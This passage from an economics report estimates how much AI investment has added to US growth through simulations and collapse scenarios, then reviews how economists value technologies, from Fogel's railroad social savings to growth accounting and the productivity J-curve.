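Furman has now replaced his guess with a simulation. He used FRB/US, a model of the American economy that the Fed's staff have relied on since 1996. It has 284 equations describing how households, businesses, the government and financial markets affect each other, about 60 of them estimated from decades of data. He proceeded as follows:

1. He measured how far spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment had risen above its 2015 to 2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.
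2. He assumed that 75% of the excess went on imports, with a share of nearly 90% for computers and only about 10% for construction.
3. He let the Fed respond as it usually does, moving interest rates gradually when inflation or output departs from its goals.
4. He added the rise in AI share prices in a separate step.

The data centers alone made GDP about 0.3% higher than it would have been and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower. With the stock market included, GDP was 0.6% higher and unemployment 0.3 points lower.

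Those figures are differences in the size of the economy after nine quarters. A 0.6% difference over that period is a little under 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, far too little to separate normal growth from stagnation. Furman warns that this is only one model and isn't definitive. It leaves out any productivity gains from AI, and it assumes people form their expectations from past patterns, so a new AI system can't change their view of the future. A higher import share, which he thinks the trade data may support, would make the effect even smaller.

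The effect of the data centers, 0.3% of GDP, almost exactly equals the spending that went to American producers. Some crowding out must have occurred in the simulation, because interest rates rose. But the builders and electricians also spent their wages, adding to demand, and the two effects seem to have roughly canceled out so far. If so, imports account for nearly all of the reduction that Furman guessed came from imports and replacement together.

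According to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026), University of Hawaiʻi economist Byron Gangnes estimated that growth over the past year would have been a little over half a percentage point to just over 1 point lower without AI investment and the gains in share prices. That effect is two to four times Furman's yearly average, probably in part because the boom was strongest in the past year, while Furman's average includes its slow start. Gangnes still concluded that the economy would probably not have been in a recession.

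A simple illustrative calculation made for this report, not a published estimate, gives results in the same range. It starts from growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and the Federal Reserve economists' estimate that AI's net contribution that quarter was 0.73 percentage points.

| Assumption | Calculation | Growth without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces AI spending | 2.1 − 0.73 | About 1.4% |
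| Other spending replaces half of it | 2.1 − 0.37 | About 1.7% |
| Nothing replaces it, and the wealth effect also disappears | 2.1 − 0.73 − 0.25 | About 1.1% |

The calculation combines figures that aren't really comparable. The 0.73 is an annualized rate for a single quarter, and it is unusually high, since the same method gives 0.14 for the quarter before. The 0.25 is Goldman's estimate for a whole year. Furman's half partly reflects imports, which the Fed economists have already subtracted, so the 1.7% may count them twice and be too high. BEA has since raised its estimate of growth in that quarter to 2.5%, which would lift every result by 0.4 points if AI's contribution stayed the same.

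The calculation also treats all growth in software spending as AI, which makes growth without AI look too low. It omits the exports of chip designs that the official figures miss, any effect of AI on productivity, and the wages that data center workers spend in local shops. The most pessimistic row still shows growth above 1%, even though it assumes that the Fed would not have responded as both investment and consumption weakened.

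### If AI spending stops rising

AI spending adds to growth only when it increases, so its contribution would fade once spending leveled off. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts that spending will come close to leveling off by 2028, with AI investment rising from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. Those are increases of 0.7% and 0.3% of GDP. If three quarters of the money goes abroad, as Furman assumes, AI would add roughly 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2027 and less than 0.1 in 2028, even though spending would be higher that year.

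Furman ran this case through the Fed's model as well. If the excess spending stays at the 1.6% of GDP that he expects it to reach by the end of 2026, GDP will be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 than without the boom, compared with 0.3% now. If spending keeps growing by another half a percent of GDP each year, the figure is 0.7%. A plateau would thus cost roughly a tenth of a point of growth a year compared with a continued boom. (These figures leave out the stock market.)

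The wealth effect fades in the same way. Households that have become richer may keep spending more, but their spending grows faster only while their shares are still rising. Hatzius expects the effect to shrink over the next year even if shares do fairly well. He also wrote that the AI boom's boost to growth would peak in late 2026 or early 2027.

A plateau might cause chip makers' shares to fall, though. Their price depends on how much investors expect sales to grow, and some investors have presumably paid for growth that a plateau would rule out.

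### If AI spending collapses

A collapse would probably begin when investors decided that AI companies wouldn't earn enough to justify their share prices. Companies would find it harder to raise money and would cancel projects. Electricians and engineers would lose work, households with shares would spend less, and shops and restaurants would sell less to both groups. If lenders had also lost money, they might refuse loans to businesses outside AI.

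A fall in imports would soften the initial effect on growth, because much of the canceled equipment would have come from abroad. Chinn writes in Econbrowser that the falls in investment and imports could nearly offset each other if they have similar knock-on effects on the rest of the economy. The consultancy Capital Economics expects countries that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, to suffer more than the United States. It also notes that data center projects take a long time and that technology companies employ relatively few people, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*.

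The damage would therefore come mostly through the stock market. Bivens estimated its size by assuming that share prices would fall from about 40 times company earnings to 30 times, slightly above the average from 1989 to 2019. American households owned about $40 trillion in shares, so they would lose $10 trillion. If they cut their spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, it would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Bivens thought this would probably not push a healthy economy into recession even if it all happened in one year.

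Relative to the economy, the loss would be about half as big as the one after the housing bubble burst in 2006. Each dollar lost would also do less harm, because people cut their spending two or three times as much when they lose a dollar of housing wealth.

Bigger falls are possible. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen by more than 25% five times since the middle of the 20th century. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), the Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach studied falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the index. They found that household spending has become more sensitive to share prices over time, and that the resulting drops in consumption would be large by historical standards. If households cut spending by 2 to 3 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, a 50% fall in Bivens's $40 trillion would reduce spending by $400 billion to $600 billion,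 or about 1.3% to 1.9% of GDP. Combined with canceled data centers, that could well cause a recession.

Debt could make an AI bust worse. Bivens was not very worried about this in early 2026, because companies were still paying for most of their AI investment out of profits. When the internet bubble burst in 2001, shareholders lost money but few lenders did. The housing crash of 2008 was more destructive because homeowners and banks had borrowed against houses, and one unpaid debt led to another.

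The AI boom has since moved somewhat closer to the second pattern. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, reports that in late 2025 the major AI companies began to invest more than their operations brought in, and that they raised over $100 billion of new debt. They have also promised hundreds of billions of dollars in future data center rent that won't appear on their balance sheets for years. These sums are still much smaller than the mortgage debts of 2008, but outsiders can't easily tell who would bear the losses.

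Forecasters mostly expect a slowdown if the boom ends, but they disagree about the chance of something worse. In Furman's simulation, the end of the data center boom and the loss of the AI stock gains together take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second. In 2025 he had thought a shallow recession was possible, one the Fed could counter by cutting rates. The Fed's model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, only faster, but real busts tend to be messier. Chinn calculated that the loss of wealth alone would not turn growth negative, but added that a disorderly fall in the markets would create uncertainty that itself depresses spending, and concluded, "So who knows". Gangnes and the Economic Policy Institute both take the risk of recession seriously, and the institute adds that a stock market crash would almost certainly bring down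 much of the AI investment too.

Fear of a collapse is a good reason to watch AI companies' debts and keep unemployment insurance working. But the damage from a collapse would depend on how exposed the economy is to AI spending, and is very weak evidence of what AI is worth. If a country that spent 4% of its GDP every year on giant statues suddenly stopped, quarry workers and sculptors would lose their jobs and the country might well fall into recession. The statues would still be worth only as much as people enjoyed them, and if the country had never started carving them, those workers would have had other jobs.

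Conversely, Bivens points out that AI could greatly raise productivity without making money for its developers, for instance if competition drives prices down. Shares would then crash and the economy might shrink for a while, making AI look like a failure just as it was becoming most useful, though most people would be better off in the long run.

### If new models come more slowly

Carollo and colleagues divide the work of data centers into research, which tests new methods, training, which produces new models, and inference, which runs finished models for users. A policy that slows the development of new models would directly affect only research and training. In Goldman Sachs' *AI Investment Is Shifting as Inference, Enterprise Adoption Accelerate* (2026), two investors at the firm's asset management arm describe spending as moving toward inference.

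Furman told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that people were using only a small part of what current models can do, so he would expect productivity gains even if the models never improved again. Companies still working out how to use AI would have no reason to stop.

The best argument for expecting serious damage is that share prices could fall. Chinn lists a change in the perceived policy environment among the things that could make investors less hopeful about AI, and today's prices probably reflect an expectation that models will keep getting better. A strict and unexpected ban on training might therefore set off the collapse that Sacks described. A rule that delays each new model by a few months for safety tests would give investors much less reason to sell. Capital Economics forecasts a slowdown without a recession if demand for AI services stays firm, and customers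 would keep every service they already have during such a delay.

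## How have economists valued a technology against a world without it?

Economic historians have argued since the 1960s about how much poorer the United States would have been without railroads. Their estimates of the loss in 1890 range from less than 3% to 27% of national output, depending mainly on what they think would have happened instead.

Before then, many historians considered railroads indispensable to American growth. Christopher Savage wrote that the development of farming and industry and the settlement of the West "would scarcely have been possible" without them. The economist W. W. Rostow called their influence "decisive" in starting self-sustained growth. The evidence looked strong. Chicago had overtaken St. Louis because it had better rail connections. In the early 1850s boats carried six times as much freight as railroads, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much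 as boats.

In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), the economist Robert Fogel objected that this evidence showed only that railroads were cheaper for shippers, not how much cheaper. Suppose a Chicago merchant sells wheat for 90 cents a bushel and makes a profit of 9 cents. If rail saves him 2 cents a bushel, his profit rises by 22%, so he and all his competitors will abandon boats. Yet the country would save only $3.3 million a year, compared with a national product of about $12 billion at the time. A technology can therefore take over a whole market while adding very little to national income. According to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?*, a business school still teaches the paper, partly as a warning that people easily overstate the benefits of new things.

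### Social saving

Fogel's measure of what railroads were worth is called the social saving. It is the extra cost of doing without a technology by using the best alternative:

social saving = (unit cost of the alternative − actual unit cost) × quantity

If a million people pay $8 for something that would have cost them $10 without an invention, the social saving is $2 million. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), a survey of the method, gives this example and also applies the formula to Ford's production line. The price of a Model T fell by $786 between 1909 and 1916, in 1916 dollars. Ford sold 577,036 of the cars in 1916, so the social saving was about $453 million, or 1% of US GDP.

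The social savings formula leaves out the return on the money invested in the technology. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, explains that if investors had not put their money into railroads, they would have earned a normal return on something else. Growth accounting includes that return in the technology's contribution to growth.

### Fogel's calculation

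Fogel began with the wheat, corn, beef and pork that Midwestern cities sent to the East and South in 1890. He asked what it would have cost to send the same goods between the same cities by water, with wagons for the last few miles where necessary.

Shipping by water cost much less per mile than shipping by rail. Wheat traveled from Chicago to New York for about 0.14 cents per ton-mile by water and 0.52 cents by rail. Water routes were longer, averaging 1,574 miles compared with 926, but the total freight bill would still have been $38 million lower without railroads. Fogel then added the costs that freight rates didn't include.

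| Cost of using water instead of rail | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Lost cargo | 6 |
| Moving goods from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Larger inventories | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Canals and river works paid for by taxpayers | 18 |
| Social saving | 70 |

Boats were slow and many waterways closed for five months a year, which had seemed a decisive argument against canals. Fogel answered it by including the cost of inventories. He assumed that without railroads, eastern merchants would have kept half a year's shipments in stock. Those goods were worth about $297 million, so holding them would have cost $18 million a year at 6% interest, plus $30 million a year for storage.

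The $70 million total was 0.6% of gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP. Fogel rounded it up to about 1% and calculated that a loss of that size would have set the economy back by roughly three months.

His 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, added the journey from farms to the Midwestern cities. Here the railroads had mostly replaced wagons, which were far more expensive. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in a paper also called *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, summarize the steps:

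1. Shipments between regions would have cost $73 million more without railroads.
2. Farms more than 40 miles from a navigable waterway might have closed, because wagons would have cost too much. Fogel counted the entire rent on that land as lost, which came to $154 million.
3. Farms closer to the water would have paid up to $94 million more for transport.

These add up to $321 million, or 2.7% of GNP. This figure covers only farm products, although later writers often quote it as the value of the whole railroad system. Fogel got 4.7% when he extended the calculation to all freight, using fairly crude assumptions. Neither figure includes passengers, whose gains two other economists later put at 2.6%.

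### Canals, wagons or nothing

Fogel also calculated what railroads would have been worth if wagons had been the only alternative. Wagons cost about 25 cents per ton-mile, while rail cost less than a cent. Hauling the wheat and corn 900 miles by wagon would have cost an extra $2.86 billion. With livestock and road upkeep, the total would have been about $4 billion, more than a third of GNP.

The same railroads are worth about 1% of GNP in long-distance farm trade if boats are available and over 33% if they are not. The larger figure is 43% more than everything American agriculture earned, so farmers would have stopped shipping grain that far rather than pay it. If there were no alternative, not even wagons, the cost of replacing the railroads would be infinite, and so would their estimated value.

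Fogel also planned a hypothetical system of 37 canals, totaling 5,000 miles, and studied the terrain to check that engineers could have dug them. He estimated that they would have avoided 30% of the losses on trips from farms to Midwestern markets, reducing his figure for farm products from 2.7% to about 2.1% of GNP. These canals belong in a comparison with a world that never had railroads, because Americans would have had decades to dig them, but not in a comparison with one where the railroads disappeared overnight in 1890.

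The alternative also helps explain why estimates differ so much between countries. Most of these figures for freight come from Crafts:

| Country | Year | Social saving (% of GNP) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1890 | 4.7 |
| England and Wales | 1865 | 4.1 |
| England and Wales | 1890 | 10.2 |
| Russia | 1907 | 4.6 |
| India | 1900 | 9.0 |
| Spain | 1912 | 18.5, later revised to between 7 and 11 |
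| Brazil | 1913 | 18.0 |
| Argentina | 1913 | 26.0 |
| Mexico | 1910 | 31.5 |

Britain and the United States already had good canals and coastal shipping when railroads arrived. Mexico and Brazil had few canals, so their railroads replaced expensive road transport. But Leunig points out that this explanation doesn't fit Russia, or China, where the estimate for 1933 is only 0.5%. Perhaps these countries had built too few railroads to save much, or had better waterways than Mexico.

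The estimates also come from researchers who made different assumptions. For Spain, researchers cut the estimate by roughly half or more after finding that road transport had been cheaper than they thought. Even for the United States in 1890, the economic historian Albert Fishlow believed the saving on freight was at least 10% of GDP, twice Fogel's figure.

One economist studied cinema in three countries using the same method for the same year, so the results can be compared. Leunig reports that in 1938 the social saving from cinema, compared with live entertainment, was 2.3% of GDP in the United States and only 0.32% in Britain. Much of the difference arose because live shows were much cheaper in Britain.

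### Objections to the method

The formula assumes that people would have bought just as much at the higher price, which is rarely true. Without the production line, a Model T would have cost more than three times as much in 1916, and Ford could not have sold 577,036 of them. Many buyers would have gone without a car, and they would have lost less than $786 each because the car was not worth that much extra to them. If a 1% rise in price reduces sales by about 1%, the gain from the production line is a little over half of Leunig's $453 million.

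Fogel knew his method overstated the gain and considered this an advantage. He wanted to show that railroads had not been indispensable, and a small estimate was more convincing if it was also an upper limit. He later accepted that economists should estimate how demand responds to price, and reported that a plausible response would cut his figure for agriculture by 28%. Crafts suggests that freight estimates in general are about double the true gain because they ignore this response. By the formula he gives, however, they are that high only where the alternative to rail cost about nine times as much. Where it cost twice as much, they are about 20% too high.

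In 1968, Peter McClelland, another economic historian, criticized the formula's use of prices. If a railroad lowers its fares only because it accepts a smaller profit, passengers gain what its owners lose, and the country as a whole is no richer. Researchers mostly use prices anyway, because records of costs are scarce.

McClelland also objected that canals might have become congested and more expensive if they had carried all the railroads' freight. Fogel had considered this and thought only the Erie Canal in New York State was likely to have a problem. It carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and had room for 10 million. Without railroads it might have needed to carry 13 million, but New York's later Barge Canal could handle more than that. Donaldson and Hornbeck found that higher water shipping rates would have made the loss from removing railroads 22% larger, which matters but isn't enough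 to turn a small loss into a disaster.

Paul David raised a more serious objection in 1969. When transport is cheap, a factory can sell to the whole country, and large factories often produce each item at a lower cost. Fogel's formula includes the savings on freight but not these savings on production. David suggested that the full benefit could be ten times the social saving. Leunig replies that David gave no examples of industries where this happened, but offers one himself. By 1897 the mail-order company Sears had a 786-page catalog, and it could hardly have run that business with canal boats. Crafts cites simulations in which such effects raise the benefits of better transport by up to 50%, which is substantial but far less than David's tenfold increase.

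Railroads may also have prompted other inventions and industries. Rostow credited them with creating the modern coal, iron and engineering industries. Fogel answered that this was true only if railroads bought a large share of what those industries made, bought it from American firms, and needed much more of it than boats and wagons would have. The second condition also matters for the AI boom, which uses imported servers. Fogel's answer covers purchases of iron and coal, but not ideas that nobody would have had without railroads. The social saving can't measure those ideas either.

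### Railroads and the price of farmland

Donaldson and Hornbeck measured the value of railroads by their effect on farmland prices. Farmers will pay more for land if they can get their crops to market cheaply, so a railroad should raise land prices nearby. However, comparing counties with and without railroads would be misleading, because a new line in Iowa also affects farmers in Ohio, who may lose customers to Iowa or find new ones there.

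The economists therefore calculated each county's "market access", which is high if the county can trade cheaply with many people. They used digital maps of railroads and waterways to find the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. A simplified version of their measure, from Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, is:

market access of a county = sum over all other counties of (population ÷ trade cost^θ)

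The exponent θ measures how strongly trade falls as it becomes more expensive. If θ were 4, doubling the cost of trading with a city would make that city count for a sixteenth as much.

Between 1870 and 1890, a 10% increase in market access raised the value of a county's farmland by about 11%. Donaldson and Hornbeck then removed all railroads from their map, recalculated market access and estimated that American farmland would have lost 64% of its value, equivalent to an annual loss of 3.4% of GNP. In the version published in 2016, the estimated annual loss is 3.2% of GNP.

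This is only slightly more than Fogel's 2.7%, but the method could never have produced a very large number. All the farmland in the country earned 5.35% of GNP, so the measured loss could not have exceeded that even if every acre had become worthless.

Donaldson and Hornbeck disagree with Fogel more about the alternatives. They find that his extra canals would have prevented only 13% of the loss, and better country roads about 20%. The canals would have brought most farms within 40 miles of water, but the railroads formed a much denser network, and in 1890 farmers hauled their crops an average of only 10 miles to a station.

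### Why manufacturing gives a much larger answer

In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) applied the idea of market access to manufacturing and found that removing the railroads would have reduced GDP by up to 26.7%. They attribute the size of the loss to American factories being too small. A typical county's manufacturers spent about $80 on materials, wages and capital for every $100 of goods they sold. In a perfectly competitive economy, firms would have expanded until the last $100 of goods cost about $100 to make. Many didn't, perhaps because they couldn't borrow enough or because they limited production to keep prices high.

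Suppose cheap freight lets one of these factories double its output. It uses another $80 of inputs to make another $100 of goods, so the country gains $20 on top of whatever it saves on transport. Fogel's method leaves out the $20 because it assumes that an extra $80 of inputs is worth exactly $80 wherever people use it. Landowners don't receive the gain, so land prices don't reflect it either.

For the same reason, the social saving is no longer an upper limit on the loss. Fogel reasoned that if people shipped less without railroads, they would give up only the shipments they valued least, so the loss would be smaller than his formula implied. But if the factories that shrink without railroads were producing goods worth more than their inputs, the drop in their output makes the loss bigger.

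The size of the loss also depends on how many people would have lived in the United States. Hornbeck and Rotemberg considered several possibilities:

| Population without railroads | Loss (% of GDP) | Fall in workers' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5 | 33% |
| 33% lower | 14 | 22% |
| 51% lower | 20 | 13% |
| 66% lower | 26.7 | None |

The 26.7% is the value of the lost output minus the value of the labor, materials and capital that the smaller economy no longer used. It doesn't mean that the average American would have been a quarter poorer, because in the last row so many people stay away or leave that the remaining workers are as well off as they were with railroads. In the first row, everyone stays, crowds into places near the water and earns much less in real terms.

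The 5.5% is the result most comparable with Fogel's, because he also assumed that the country would have had the same population. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add his 2.7% for the direct cost of transport to get about 8%, three times his estimate. The rest of the 27% comes mainly from having far fewer workers in an economy where each one produced more than he cost. Donaldson and Hornbeck had also predicted a 58% fall in population, but it hardly affected their estimate because they assumed that an extra worker added output worth no more than his wage.

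These results depend heavily on how well the old census figures measure the gap between what inputs cost and what they produced. If there was no gap, the additional loss is zero. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that farms had the same gaps as factories, and without that assumption the 26.7% falls to 16.5%. On the other hand, they leave out any inventions that railroads encouraged. They also find that the gaps in modern American manufacturing are at least as large as in the 19th century, so a widely used technology could still be worth much more than it saves its users directly.

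Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that each dollar invested in railroads brought the country 48 cents a year, and that the railroad companies and their lenders received only about 7% of that. The profits of a technology's owners can therefore be a very poor measure of its value.

### What a claim about a technology's worth has to specify

To value a technology, economists have to name the alternative and estimate its cost, including hidden costs such as Fogel's winter inventories. The result also depends on how much time people have to adjust. Fogel assumed that people had already adapted as well as they could and that nobody was out of work. Suddenly losing the railroads would have been much worse, because canals take years to dig and farmers on the Great Plains would have had no other way to sell their wheat in the meantime.

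The loss also depends on whether the technology disappears or just stops spreading. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that if railroad building had stopped in 1880, the loss by 1890 would have been 2.6%, a tenth of the loss from having no railroads.

The alternative to AI depends on the use. Suppose an AI system answers a customer's question for 50 cents, while older software would have done it for $1 and an employee for $5. The AI saves 50 cents if the company would have used the software and $4.50 if it would have used the employee. For the money that goes into data centers, the alternative is whatever else investors would have funded. Anyone who claims that the economy would not grow without AI has to show that all these alternatives would have added almost nothing to growth.

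## How is a technology's effect on productivity measured?

Growth accounting is the usual method for studying technology and productivity. It splits the growth of output into a part that comes from more labor, a part that comes from more capital (equipment, buildings and software), and a remainder. The American economist Robert Solow pioneered the method in 1957. It uses only records of what happened, whereas Fogel had to imagine an America without railroads to estimate their value.

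### Growth accounting step by step

Suppose workers receive 60% of a country's income and the owners of capital receive 40%. Growth accounting uses these shares as weights. It assumes that businesses keep hiring people and buying machines until the last dollar they spend on either brings in only a dollar. What each input earns then reflects what it adds, so 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%, and 1% more capital raises it by about 0.4%. This gives:

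output growth = labor's share × growth of hours + capital's share × growth of capital + TFP growth

Economists can't observe TFP growth directly, so they measure the other terms and call the remainder TFP growth. It reflects new inventions and better management, but also errors in the data. In 1956 the economist Moses Abramovitz called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance", a description quoted in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025).

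Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides turns this into an equation for output per hour:

labor productivity growth = capital's share × growth of capital per hour + TFP growth

The first term on the right is capital deepening. In the example below, output grows by 3% in a year, hours by 1% and capital by 4%.

| | Growth | Weight | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
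| Capital | 4% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| TFP (the remainder) | – | – | 0.8 |
| Output | 3% | – | 3.0 |

Output per hour grew by 2%. Capital per hour grew by 3%, so capital deepening contributed 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points and total factor productivity (TFP) contributed the other 0.8.

To study one technology, economists separate its capital from other capital and give it its own share of income. Companies don't report that share in their accounts, so Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimated it for computers by calculating how much a computer has to earn to be worth buying. In 1997, a personal computer had to earn about 68% of its value in a year to cover a normal return of about 4%, depreciation of 30% and a 34% fall in computer prices. A dollar of computers therefore gets a much larger weight than a dollar of office buildings, which last for decades.

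### Where a technology shows up

A new technology can raise labor productivity in three ways. If a factory learns to build the same computer with half the labor, total factor productivity (TFP) rises in the computer industry. Computers then become cheaper, so an insurance company buys more of them and each clerk has more equipment to work with, which is called capital deepening. Later the insurer notices that one clerk with a computer can settle a claim that used to pass through four departments. It reorganizes and gets more done with the same staff and machines, which raises TFP in insurance.

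The first of these gains is counted in the country where the factory is. When a Taiwanese plant makes AI chips more efficiently, Taiwan's TFP rises. The United States gets the capital deepening when its businesses invest in those chips, plus any gains they make by working differently.

The gain from reorganizing is the hardest to measure because it ends up in the same remainder as the effects of everything else that changed in insurance that year.

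### What steam and computers added

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) calculated how many percentage points steam added to the yearly growth of output per worker in Britain.

| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

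James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam contributed almost nothing to productivity growth during the decades usually called the industrial revolution, because there were too few engines. In 1830 steam supplied only as much power as water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital.

Crafts used Fogel's social saving method for the TFP part of these estimates. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower of steam fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Britain was using 9.66 million horsepower by 1910, so the saving was about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

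Crafts's broader growth accounts imply that Britain's output per worker grew by a little over 1% a year in the mid-19th century, which would mean that steam supplied about a quarter of the growth between 1830 and 1870. That is a lot for one technology, but Crafts still concludes that steam should not be the main explanation for Britain's 19th-century growth.

Computers had a larger effect. Oliner and Sichel, who both worked at the Federal Reserve, divided up the growth of output per hour in American businesses outside farming:

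| Contribution (points a year) | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of computers, software and communications equipment | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| TFP in making computers and their chips | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Other capital | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| More skilled workers | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| All other TFP | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.66 |

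Their best-known result is that information technology accounted for about two thirds of the speed-up in productivity growth in the late 1990s. Technology's contribution, the sum of the first two rows, rose by 0.72 percentage points between the last two periods, while productivity growth rose by 1.05 points. Technology accounted for a smaller share, 53%, of all productivity growth in 1996–1999.

Crafts reports a 2002 update by the same economists, which puts technology's contribution at 0.68 points for 1974–1990 and 1.79 for 1996–2001. Even the earlier figure is well above steam's contribution in its best period. Part of the gap comes from American statisticians' generous adjustment for the quality of computers, but Crafts estimates that this adds only about 0.2 points.

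The results depend on assumptions that can't be settled with the data. Oliner and Sichel estimated that computer hardware alone added 0.58 percentage points to output growth in 1996–1998. Karl Whelan, a colleague at the Federal Reserve, got 0.82 by assuming that most computers stay fully productive until their owners scrap them. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got 0.36, partly because they assumed that new equipment takes a year to become useful. Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve, got minus 0.27 for a longer period because he subtracted the disruption that new computers cause.

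### Attribution is not a counterfactual

None of these figures shows how much slower growth would have been without computers. Crafts says so, and calls that a much harder question. The answer depends on what businesses would have bought instead, and on whether computers also prompted investments that businesses would not otherwise have made.

The table above gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Capital other than information technology added 0.36 points a year before 1990 and only 0.16 in the late 1990s. Suppose it would have kept adding 0.36 if companies had not spent so much on computers. Then capital deepening in the late 1990s would have been 0.74 points lower without computers, not 0.94. But the contribution of other capital may have fallen for unrelated reasons, which growth accounting cannot rule out.

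The method also assumes that every kind of capital earns the same net return, which is a poor assumption when an investment boom goes too far. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that in late 2002 only 10% of the long-distance optical fibers in Europe and North America carried any signals. If AI companies build servers that then stand idle, growth accounting will still credit those servers with a normal return. Because total output is measured separately, the missing production will show up as lower TFP. AI's contribution would look too large, and the rest of the economy would look more sluggish than it was.

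### Why the gains come late

Economists use the term general-purpose technology for the few inventions that eventually affect almost everything. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined such technologies by three properties: many industries use them, they keep improving, and they make invention in other industries more productive. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that they called the third property "innovational complementarities".

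*Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) gives an example of how one technology can lead to advances in other industries. Cheap microchips made video games possible, and video games created demand for graphics chips. These chips turned out to be good at doing many calculations at once, so other industries adopted them. Today's AI models run mostly on later versions of those chips.

The third property also causes delay, because people first have to develop the further inventions. Paul David, the economic historian who criticized Fogel's method, made this argument about electricity in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove the machines through shafts and belts, and each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved some energy, but the larger gain came when owners gave machines their own motors and could arrange the factory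 to suit the work. That often required a new building, and owners were reluctant to tear down a working factory just to get a better layout. Electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened.

Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years, and for a different reason. The early engines burned too much coal. For the same amount of work, an engine burned about 30 pounds of coal before Watt, 12.5 pounds with Watt's design and 5 pounds by the middle of the 19th century. In the United States, steam became cheaper than water power in most places only in the 1850s, so manufacturers had good reason to keep using water wheels until then.

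In 1987 Solow remarked that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Many economists, like David, explained this by saying that businesses needed time to learn to use them. Oliner and Sichel had a simpler explanation. They argued that there weren't many computers, so it was unrealistic to expect a large effect. In the early 1990s the stock of hardware was growing by about 17% a year, but it earned only 1.4% of business income. Multiplying the two gives hardware's contribution to output growth, about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

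These explanations lead to different expectations about a new technology. If the equipment is still too expensive or scarce, productivity should rise as it improves and businesses buy more of it. If businesses need to reorganize, they can own plenty of excellent equipment for years with little gain in productivity.

### The productivity J-curve

When a company pays its staff to redesign how the office runs, the national accounts count their hours as input but mostly don't count the better-run office as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this omission makes productivity growth look too low when a technology is new and too high later.

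A hypothetical company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. In period 1, ten of them spend the year reorganizing the company around AI instead of doing their usual work. In period 2, all 100 do their usual work and produce 12% more than before the reorganization.

| | Before | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | $10.0m | $9.0m | $11.2m |
| Unrecorded reorganization | – | $1.0m | – |
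| Total output | $10.0m | $10.0m | $11.2m |
| Recorded productivity growth | – | −10% | 24% |
| Growth with reorganization counted | – | 0% | 12% |

In period 1, measured productivity collapses, though everyone is working as usefully as before. In period 2, the measured gain is twice as large as the real one. Even 12% overstates TFP growth, because the reorganization was a $1 million investment and some of the extra output is the return on it. If a normal return is $200,000 a year, TFP rose by about 10%. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

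Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would have put US TFP 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. This gap in the level of TFP built up gradually. If it took 40 years, for instance, the official figures understated TFP growth by a little under 0.4 percentage points a year.

One objection is that people can cite a delay to excuse any technology that has no results, since a useless invention and an early general-purpose technology may look the same in the productivity statistics for years. Historical examples don't help much, because historians pick them with hindsight. They study the slow start of the electric motor, for example, because the motor eventually succeeded.

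People can check some of the J-curve's claims, though, including how much hidden investment it requires. As with data centers, a high but steady level of hidden investment hardly affects output growth. To hide 1 percentage point of growth every year, businesses would have to increase their unrecorded investment by about 1% of GDP every year. In the United States, that investment would be $320 billion above its starting level in the first year, $640 billion above it in the second, and so on. Surveys of how employees spend their time, and of what companies spend on training and consultants, should pick up an increase that large.

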